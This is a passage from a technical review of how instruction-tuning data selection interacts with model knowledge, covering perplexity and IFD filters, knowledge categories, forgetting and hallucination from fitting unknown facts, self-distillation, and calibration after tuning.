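A second response to the same instruction would help to distinguish tokens that vary freely, such as stylistic openings, from tokens that depend on something the model doesn't know. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes models that predict pairs of answers. Showing such a model the first answer usually raised the probability of the knowledge-dependent tokens in the second but usually made little difference to the freely varying ones. Perplexity and IFD are computed from only one response, so they don't allow this comparison.

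### A known fact, an unknown fact and a story

Three invented examples show how these differences affect the two scores. The known fact is a short answer that the model can recall, the unknown fact is a short answer that it can't, and the story is one of many that would satisfy the instruction.

| Response | Loss with instruction | Loss without instruction | Perplexity | IFD (ratio of losses) | IFD (ratio of perplexities) |
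|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unknown fact | 3.6 | 4.0 | 36.6 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Story | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Ranking the examples from highest to lowest perplexity puts the unknown fact first, the story second and the known fact last. Ranking them from highest to lowest IFD, with either formula, puts the story ahead of the unknown fact and leaves the known fact last.

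A model may find two facts equally hard to predict without their questions, even if it knows only one of them. Adding the question makes the known fact easy to predict but hardly helps with the unknown one. Among short factual answers, a high IFD score is therefore a sign that the model doesn't know the fact. A story can score even higher because its instruction leaves most of the wording open, though it may contain no new facts.

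Requests for stories were the most common kind in Li and colleagues' top 5% of Alpaca, but factual explanations appeared too, so the score alone doesn't show whether the selected data contains more unknown facts than the full dataset. The same filter might select many unknown facts from a pool of trivia questions, but mostly creative writing from a pool of general chat.

Unfamiliar style affects the two IFD formulas differently. Suppose an odd format adds 1.0 to both losses of the known fact, making them 1.2 and 5.0. The ratio of losses rises from 0.05 to 0.24, so the example looks harder although the fact is no less familiar. The ratio of perplexities stays at 0.02 because it depends only on the difference between the losses. The format's effect cancels exactly only if it adds the same loss with and without the instruction. An instruction that asks for the odd format would reduce the extra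 loss only when the instruction is present.

Neither formula can identify the errors that Lei and colleagues warned about. A false answer could have the same two losses as the unknown fact if the model has learned the right answer, or the same two losses as the known fact if the model has learned the false one.

### Four categories of knowledge

Questioning a model repeatedly is a more direct way to find out what it knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions about facts in Wikidata. They asked each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

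This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. The share of correct answers determines the category:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
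| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For Toledo District, the model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan, the capital of Belize, with others. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", while "journalist" appeared only in sampled answers.

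The team then trained models on each category, which provides a check on the labels. None of these models answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so the unknown label seems to be mostly right. Sampling also identified unknown questions more accurately than a test that takes less compute, in which the model judges whether the reference answer is true. When both methods labelled a similar share of questions as unknown, the tuned model later answered more of the ones picked by the second test correctly. Using fewer than 10 prompts also made the labels less accurate.

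The categories are still somewhat noisy. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Of the 100 non-matching answers they inspected, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. Guessing can also make a model appear to know a fact it doesn't. Only 5% of questions about which country a place is in were classified as unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where a person was born. Part of that gap may reflect how few countries there are to guess from.

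A model may also hold information that it can't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling therefore tests whether a model can recall a fact, and some facts labeled unknown by this method are at least partly encoded in the model.

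One question from that study shows how much the wording of a correct answer matters. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, the model Gemma 2 9B gave these length-normalised probabilities, which convert directly into perplexities:

| Answer | Correct? | Length-normalised probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.873 | 1.1 |
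| BMW Group | No | 0.114 | 8.8 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.110 | 9.1 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.001 | About 1,000 |

The dataset's reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among the 1,000 samples, although "Volvo" did. A perplexity filter would treat the example as extremely unfamiliar if the answer were "Volvo Buses", but only moderately unfamiliar if it were "Volvo". Across all the models and question types in the study, asking the model whether an answer was true separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer's probability did.

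### How well loss separates known from unknown questions

Wang and colleagues use the loss to test whether an example is familiar to the model, because sampling many answers during training would take too long. An example counts as known if the loss on its reference answer is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, they check which questions in a small labelled set the model currently answers correctly, then try a range of values. They keep the one that maximises the share of known questions identified plus the share of unknown questions identified. They repeat this as training proceeds, because the losses keep changing.

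The results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over training, depend heavily on the type of question:

| Dataset | Type of answer | Accuracy | Known questions identified | Unknown questions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| HotpotQA | Open | 83.6% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
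| MedMCQA | Open | 83.7% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

(MedMCQA is a set of medical questions that normally comes with options. The team removed them and used the text of the right option as the answer.)

The figures of about 99% are less impressive than they look. On a yes-or-no question, the loss and the label measure almost the same thing, because a model answers correctly when it gives the right option more than half of the probability, which means a loss below 0.69. With four options, the link between loss and label is looser but still close. The result of about 84% on open questions is a better guide to instruction data, where responses are free text.

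A threshold with 84% accuracy can still wrongly flag many questions as unknown when the model knows most of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are unknown. At the HotpotQA rates, the threshold flags 181 of them but also flags 165 of the 800 known questions, so nearly half of the questions it flags are known.

Even this accuracy depends on the model having learned the style of the answers. Wang and colleagues first train the model briefly to teach it the task's format. This step raised the AUROC for separating known from unknown questions by loss from 0.729 to 0.888 on HotpotQA, and from 0.712 to 0.908 on MedMCQA. Before the training, a known HotpotQA question had a higher loss than an unknown one in about 27% of pairs, and afterwards in about 11%, so much of the initial error seems to have come from style and format.

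The warm-up in the original IFD method may help for the same reason. But answers in HotpotQA all look much alike, whereas an instruction dataset contains emails, code, poems and lists. A short warm-up can train a model to predict a response after an instruction, but it can't adapt the model to every format in the data. Filters that score with an untuned base model skip the warm-up.

Results from a newer model also suggest that loss carries some information about knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts about which documented sources disagree, and grades how many of the accounts a model recalls. For Qwen3.6-27B, the answers with higher perplexity included fewer complete recalls and more failures. These comparisons again use questions of one kind with answers that researchers had verified, the conditions in which loss works best as a test of knowledge.

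### When a low loss is misleading

A low loss is weaker evidence of knowledge when a model wrote the text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between the perplexity of generated texts on scientific topics and their FActScores. Its models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, often wrote text with lower perplexity but lower FActScores. Fluent text can have low perplexity whether or not it is true. Many instruction datasets consist of machine-written responses, so filtering for low perplexity does little to remove their errors.

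Length makes the problem worse, because perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose a 100-token response contains an unfamiliar name that takes up two tokens. If those two tokens have a loss of 6 each and the other 98 average 0.5, the average loss for the response is 0.61. If the model knew the name and had a loss of 0.1 on each of its tokens, the average would be 0.49. A slightly unusual style that raised the other tokens from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the average more than the unfamiliar name does.

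Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can correctly copy the first *N* bits of some infinite string α, for every *N*, and always gives the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than a half. Then for any small ε and every sufficiently large *N*, there is another string β of *N* bits that the model copies wrongly, even though its loss on the correct copy satisfies

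$$L(\beta) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the first *N* bits of α and flip one of them to get β.
2. Apply an earlier theorem, by Pasten and colleagues, which implies that flipping one bit in a long enough input barely changes the model's output probabilities.
3. The most probable output at every position is therefore still the bit from α, so the model gets the flipped bit wrong.
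4. The loss on the flipped bit is large but has an upper limit, and averaging divides it by *N*.

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is zero and the loss on β approaches zero as the string grows. Suppose a model gives 999 bits a probability of 0.999 each and the flipped bit a probability of one in a million. The loss is about 0.015 and the perplexity about 1.015, even though the copy is wrong.

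The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, provided their position encoding meets a condition that most current schemes satisfy. It also assumes greedy decoding. Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on strings of 0s, with and without a 1 at the end, using a small transformer trained to copy and the general-purpose model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two versions converged and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes favored ending its answer early.

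The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are in instruction data. A low average loss can rule them out more easily when the answer is short. If a response's token losses add up to less than 0.69, every token has a probability above one half, and greedy decoding must reproduce the response exactly. A three-token answer meets this condition if its average loss is below 0.23. A 1,000-token response would need an average below 0.0007, which is unrealistic for ordinary prose, so a low average loss on a long response doesn't guarantee that the model would have supplied the same facts itself.

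### Checking long responses claim by claim

The sampling test can be extended to long responses by testing each fact separately. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) object in *Stick to What You Know* that a claim's token probabilities depend on its phrasing and position in the response. They split each response into claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or points already in the prompt. The remaining claims include facts that the response only implies. For example, a model asked for a haiku has to know that the form has three lines.

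For each remaining claim, a stronger model writes five questions that make sense without the original response. The base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The test uses several questions in case one gives the answer away, and it allows some contradictions in case a question is too vague.

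Becker and colleagues applied this test to 3,468 English examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. A Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters knew 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge, so one response can contain both known and unknown facts, which a single score for the whole response hides. Si and colleagues' NOVA method also judges familiarity by the consistency of sampled answers. Such tests take far more computation than a perplexity filter, which processes each response once. Becker and colleagues' version needs ten answers from the base model for every claim, plus a stronger model to write the questions and judge the answers.

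## How fitting unknown facts affects hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues developed their four knowledge categories to test whether a model that learns new facts during fine-tuning gets worse at stating facts it already knew. It did, but mostly after long training, which affects how developers should judge a selection filter.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

The team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short questions about 12 types of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals. Every training set had 6,142 questions with the same mix of fact types, and only the share of unknown questions varied. Each run lasted 50 epochs, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. The team also recorded early-stopping results, taken at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

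They measured hallucination by accuracy on about 10,500 test questions that shared no subjects or answers with the training data. The model always gave an answer, so whenever it stopped getting a question right, it gave a false answer instead. About a third of the test questions were unknown to the base model, and training on other facts hardly helped with those. The tuned models therefore differ in accuracy almost entirely on facts the base model could already recall.

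At every training length, accuracy fell as the share of unknown questions rose. The drop was largest after 50 epochs, at up to 14 points. Accuracy also fell by at most 6 points on seven kinds of fact absent from the training data. For example, training on unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

### Slow fitting

The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy on new questions then declined as the model fitted the remaining unknown examples.

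Gekhman and colleagues summarised this pattern with a linear regression on results from every epoch of every run:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and each *N* counts the examples of that type that the model has fitted so far. An unknown example has no effect in this formula until the model fits it. If half of the training set is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Fitting the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%. In the actual run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The predicted drop is about the same size as the actual one, but both predicted accuracies are more than 2 points too low.

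The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. For the seven new kinds of fact, the coefficients are smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. But the number of fitted unknown examples rises with training time, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of learning new facts from other effects of long training.

### Removing the unknown examples

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the size of the training set is fixed, more unknown questions mean fewer known ones, so accuracy could fall because the unknown questions do harm or only because they replace more useful ones. To find out which, the team deleted the unknown questions from each training set without replacing them. A set that was half unknown, for instance, shrank to 3,071 questions.

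Removing the unknown questions made almost no difference at early stopping. They had neither helped nor hurt by then, and sets with many of them led to lower accuracy because they contained fewer known questions. After 50 epochs, the filtered sets did clearly better, and their lead grew with the share of unknown questions removed. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so the larger drop with unfiltered sets required both unknown facts and enough training to fit them.

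Studies of data selection often train for only a few epochs. Li and colleagues used three in the original IFD experiments, and Ivison and colleagues used two. If such short training fits few of the unknown facts, a filter that selects many of them may look no worse on factual questions than one that avoids them. Results after two epochs would then be weak evidence of how a model trained on either subset would perform after ten.

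However, the number of epochs only roughly indicates how much a model has fitted. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large effects after a single epoch. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, so they knew exactly which facts were new to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. The baseline used only known facts, while each variant used unknown facts for one attribute, such as birth year.

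The team tested the models on known facts left out of fine-tuning. For the affected attribute, accuracy was 52% lower than the baseline in relative terms after one epoch, and 54%, 53% and 49% lower after 3, 5 and 20 epochs. For larger Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, it was 81% and 74% lower after one epoch.

These losses don't closely follow the number of fitted facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had fitted about half of the unknown examples after 3 epochs and more than 95% after 20, yet the loss did not grow, possibly because the baseline model trained on known facts about the same attribute. Part of the loss may come from missing that practice. Gekhman and colleagues isolated this effect by deleting the unknown examples without replacing them. Dang and colleagues did not run that test, so their results show that one epoch can make a large difference, but not how much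 of it the unknown facts caused.

Another of their experiments suggests that the number of weight updates matters more than the number of epochs. They put similar questions into a further round of pretraining and went through the data once. With 16 texts per update, making one attribute unknown reduced accuracy on that attribute by an average of 8.5%. With one text per update, which meant many more updates from the same data, the reduction was 89%. Developers can check for this problem by asking the tuned model some of the unknown questions from its training data. If it now answers many of them correctly, it is past the point where unknown facts are likely to be neutral.

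### Why the most familiar data is not the best

If unknown facts are at best neutral, training only on facts the model knows well might be safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with sets of 6,142 questions from a single category, plus one with the natural mix of all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training data | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
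|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training on "maybe known" facts, which the base model gets right with some prompts but not others, gave the best results. Training on "highly known" facts worked just as well for highly known questions, which the model hardly ever missed anyway, but accuracy on maybe known questions was almost 10 points lower. Training on uncertain facts seems to teach the model to retrieve such facts more reliably.

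Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, whose work the next part describes, later found a stronger version of the same problem. When they trained a model only on highly known facts, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to below 5%. Adding unknown facts to the training data kept accuracy at about 14%. A filter that keeps only the factual answers with the lowest perplexity could similarly reduce accuracy, because it would tend to discard the facts the model most needs to practice.

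The natural mix did as well as the maybe known set at early stopping, although more than a third of its questions were unknown. With short training, a developer may gain little by filtering out unknown facts as long as enough uncertain ones remain. After 50 epochs, the natural mix was 1.4 points behind. Training only on unknown facts reduced accuracy the most, leaving the model wrong on 44% of highly known questions.

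### Forgetting of stored facts

For two years after these experiments, it remained unclear why learning one fact should damage a model's knowledge of another. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors to forgetting. In their account, the weight changes that store a new fact also disturb stored facts about similar subjects.

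They repeated the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off afterwards. Without the unknown questions, accuracy stayed near 96%. Each epoch had 1,000 updates, compared with about 48 in the 2024 study, which may be why the decline began after fewer epochs.

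The decline has at least three possible explanations. The model may learn a general habit of answering without knowing, new facts may compete with old ones for limited storage, or new facts may interfere with similar ones. To compare these explanations, the team taught the model up to a million invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

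The model learned both the realistic names and the codes completely, but a million realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes reduced it by about 4. A general habit of guessing or a lack of storage should have caused similar damage in both cases. With 10,000 new places, forgetting rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for partly realistic names and 10.3 for fully realistic ones. The kinds of names that caused more forgetting were also the ones that were more similar to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning.

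Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject *x* has an internal vector *k<sub>x</sub>*, called its key, and each answer *y* has an output vector *u<sub>y</sub>*. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a<sub>j</sub>* changes the score of answer *y* for a stored subject *h* by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\big\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \big\rangle \,\big\langle k_j,\; k_h \big\rangle$$

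where η is the learning rate and *ū<sub>j</sub>* is the average output vector under the model's current prediction for the new subject. The last factor measures the similarity between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A random code pushes towards Greece just as hard but has much less overlap with Milan.

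The model forgets the stored fact when a wrong answer's score overtakes the right one. For *M* new facts, the chance of this is approximately

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

Here *m<sub>h</sub>* is the right answer's original lead, *d* is the number of dimensions in the keys, and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their similarity to stored ones and the learning rate, and it should affect uncertain facts most. The experiment with real questions fits the last prediction, since accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 21 points on maybe known facts and 13 points on highly known ones.

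The formula is less reliable for predicting how much forgetting occurs. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for realistic names, where 1 means the same direction. With these values, a million codes should cause more forgetting than 10,000 realistic names, but the codes caused about 4 points of forgetting and the names caused 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as a qualitative way to predict the order of effects, not their size.

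### Learning new facts with less forgetting

The remedy they propose is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known questions and save a copy, called the teacher. They then continue training on all the data, with an extra term in the loss that penalises the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

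They set λ, the penalty weight, to 1. (The full version also adjusts how peaked both models' probabilities are.) The table compares this method with other ways of training on the same questions.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
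| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less. Applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit.

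Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected known facts, and the model still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. This worked by preventing the model from learning new facts, which is acceptable if a developer wants to teach only a format or style.

The forgetting account covers facts that a model once knew. For questions a model could never answer, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that its answers after tuning resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. Those responses can be "I don't know" instead of facts. When Gekhman and colleagues made this change to their unknown training questions, the model at early stopping answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those, an accuracy that was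 the same after 50 epochs. Its false answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, but its right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%.

### Other models and long answers

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and training on unknown facts again lowered accuracy on known ones. Final accuracy on other highly known facts was about 85% with unknown facts in the training data and 95% to 97% without them. Self-distillation kept it at about 95%.

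In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) compared training on only known examples with training on only unknown ones. They tested short questions and written biographies, and scored the biographies with FActScore. The table shows results at early stopping and after the training loss had levelled off.

| Test | Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Known | 40.30 → 38.50 | 36.05 → 34.45 |
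| EntityQuestions | Unknown | 28.25 → 24.80 | 21.15 → 18.00 |
| PopQA, also short questions | Known | 36.81 → 35.55 | 33.00 → 31.67 |
| PopQA, also short questions | Unknown | 31.28 → 26.98 | 26.94 → 20.54 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | Known | 58.25 → 49.69 | 49.16 → 39.58 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | Unknown | 55.50 → 46.90 | 47.30 → 36.67 |

On short questions, the gap between training on known and unknown data grew as training continued, as in the earlier study. At early stopping, it was already 12 and 15 points on EntityQuestions. Again, this doesn't show that the unknown facts had done harm by then, because the comparison replaces known examples with unknown ones instead of just removing them.

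For the biographies, however, choosing known data helped much less than stopping training early. Known data had an advantage of only 2 to 3 points, while long training lowered scores by 9 to 11 points with either kind of data. The advantage may have been small partly because the team sorted biographies by how accurately the base model could write about each person and called the better half known. A biography in that half could still contain many unfamiliar details, so both models would have learned new facts.

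Some of the lost knowledge seems recoverable. When Gong and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the Llama model trained on unknown EntityQuestions data rose from 28.25% to 41.55%, close to the 43.45% of the model trained on known data. They reported the prompt that worked best for the model trained on unknown data, which makes the recovery look somewhat larger. Still, that model could not have answered so many more questions if fine-tuning had erased the facts. The gap also nearly vanished on a broad multiple-choice test that was very different from the training questions. An evaluation that uses solved examples in the prompt, or only multiple-choice questions, can therefore miss harm that users would notice when they ask a plain question.

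### Consequences for selected data

A filter that favours unknown facts should cause this kind of forgetting only to the extent that training fits those facts. The linear model gives a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. Suppose a filter raises the share of unknown examples from 36% to 60% while the number of examples stays the same. If training fits all the examples, predicted accuracy falls by 3.7 points. If it fits only the known examples, predicted accuracy falls by 1.8 points, entirely because there are fewer of them. These figures come from one model and short questions, so they may not carry over to instruction data.

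Kaplan and colleagues ran the closest test on real instruction data, training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. A larger model identified the examples that contained facts and wrote questions about them. The team held out some of these questions and tested the Qwen model on 229 whose answers it already knew well.

| Training method | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
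|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Standard fine-tuning showed no sign of harm for three epochs, and then accuracy dropped by 6.6 points in one epoch. With so few questions, that drop amounts to about 15 answers, so its exact timing is uncertain. The team chose epoch 4 as the best stopping point because the model's answers did well on AlpacaEval, but its factual accuracy had already fallen by then, so judges' preferences would not have given a warning. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that early stopping is harder when a dataset covers many tasks, since each may have a different best stopping point.

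Selecting data can make a model more likely to fit unknown facts. If a developer keeps 5% of a dataset but trains for as many updates as the full dataset would need, each remaining example is repeated 20 times as often. The computation that selection could have saved would then go towards memorising any unknown facts the filter kept.

A filter's effect also depends on which known examples it discards. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy declined slowly at first when they replaced some of the known facts about an attribute with unknown ones, but dropped sharply when they left no known facts about it, even with only a few unknown ones. Difficulty-based selection could create the same condition, because among short factual answers it may keep the unknown birthplaces and drop all the known ones.

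Changing the training order can partly offset the harm from fitting unknown facts. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the data. Accuracy was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together, and close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Finishing with known facts still helped substantially when those facts left out one of the attributes, so a developer might not need a known example for every kind of unknown fact in the selected data.

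## How familiar and unfamiliar data affect confidence

Fitting a model to facts it did not learn in pretraining can make it less accurate. If the training examples are already familiar, the model can become more confident without answering more questions correctly. Instruction tuning usually raises confidence whichever examples developers choose, so any effect of familiarity is in addition to that general increase.

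### The general rise in confidence

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* tracked this rise with entropy, computed over the options of a multiple-choice question:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability the model gives to option *j*. The value is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if every option has an equal share. Entropy fell from the base to the instruction-tuned model in all nine comparisons, which covered three model pairs on three tests. The table shows the changes on MMLU, with ECE in percentage points.

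| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE, option probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

After tuning, Qwen and Mistral answered almost exactly as many questions correctly as before, but they put far more of the probability on one option. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of them, mainly because the base models had stated their confidence so inaccurately. For Llama on ARC-Easy, this error fell from 33.0 to 8.5. Whether tuning harms calibration therefore depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

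Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points on average. Asking the questions in the chat format that tuned models normally use raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

These comparisons usually include later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, but studies of supervised fine-tuning alone show the same pattern for multiple-choice questions. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared early and late checkpoints of Llama 3 8B while it trained on SciQ, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while ECE rose from 2.8 to 6.3 points. To preserve the early uncertainty, they penalised later versions of the model for moving away from an early one. This worked best when the early version was the original pretrained model or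 had only 5 to 15 training steps, which suggests that calibration starts to worsen almost immediately.

The effect can spread beyond the training material. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes models that became overconfident in low-resource languages that were not in the tuning data, even though the models got no better at them. In one setting of *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning also worsened the Brier score for stated confidence on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

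For written answers, the direction is less predictable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found about as many improvements as declines, and it found that the ranking of answers by confidence could change sharply within a single epoch. The largest drop was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than random. Average token probability tended to rise with training whether or not the answers improved. When Llama was trained on SQuAD, 51% of test answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first epoch and the end of training, and 12% lost confidence but gained quality. Measures based on agreement between repeated answers tended towards underconfidence instead.

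Some of the extra certainty is justified. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much repeated answers differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3, an open family of models. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two teachers, a model had lost 62% of the base model's variety. On the programming test MBPP, most of the loss came from wrong programs the model no longer wrote, and 38% came from narrower choices among correct ones. On the instruction-following test IFEval, narrower choices among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss. A fall in entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become overconfident.

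*BaseCal* (2026) lists four explanations that researchers have offered for overconfidence after tuning. Two concern the later stages of tuning: reward models that score confident answers higher, and preference training that concentrates probability on a few responses. The other two, forgetting and overlap between fine-tuning and pretraining data, can also apply to supervised training. The overlap explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is the most relevant to data selection.

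### Varying the share of known examples

Wang and colleagues sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, by repeatedly sampling the model's answers. They kept only the highly known and unknown questions, leaving out those the model only sometimes got right. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from 0% to 100% known questions in steps of 20%. After training Llama 3 8B on each set, they tested it on OpenBookQA and on two tests it had not trained on, ARC-Challenge and MathQA.

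Calibration got worse on all three tests as the share of known examples rose. Replacing the first fifth of the unknown examples with known ones alone increased expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy showed no regular trend, so changes in accuracy alone don't explain the worse calibration.

The pattern recurred when the team trained on MathQA and on MedMCQA, the medical questions they had converted to an open format. It also appeared in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training only small added matrices. All four models, which come from three families, had already been instruction-tuned.

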